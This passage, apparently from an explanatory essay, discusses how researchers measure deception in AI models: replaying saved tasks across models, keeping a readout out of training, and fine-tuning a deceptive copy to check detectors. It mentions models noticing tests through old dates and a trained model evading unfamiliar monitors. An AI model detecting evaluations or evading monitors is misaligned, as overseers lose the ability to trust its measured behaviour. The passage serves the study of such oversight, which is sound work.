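Ordinary use has its own drawbacks as a test. A situation in which deception would benefit a model may come up once in a million conversations. Users also bring different tasks to different models, so a difference in scores may reflect the tasks. Researchers can fix the second problem by giving several models the same saved tasks. OpenAI compared models' behaviour in a similar way, with a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6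 Sol. But replayed tasks are still slightly artificial, and a model might notice, for example, that the dates are old.

The other safeguard is to keep the measure out of training. Psychologists prefer participants who have never taken the test, and a developer can reserve a readout that it never uses to train the model or to choose which version to release. If the reserved readout and the everyday one agreed before training but disagree afterwards, the everyday one has probably stopped measuring the trait. Continued agreement is weaker evidence that the everyday one still works, because the model that McGuinness and others trained could also evade unfamiliar monitors. Outsiders would also have to trust the company's account of which measures it had used.

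Developers can also run a check that psychologists cannot. After training, they can fine-tune a copy of the model to have the trait and see whether the readout rises. If the copy becomes plainly deceptive and the score stays low, the readout no longer works on that model. Some current models still write down their thoughts about tests and oversight, which provides another kind of known case. OpenAI is using these remarks to check new detection methods before models stop making them.
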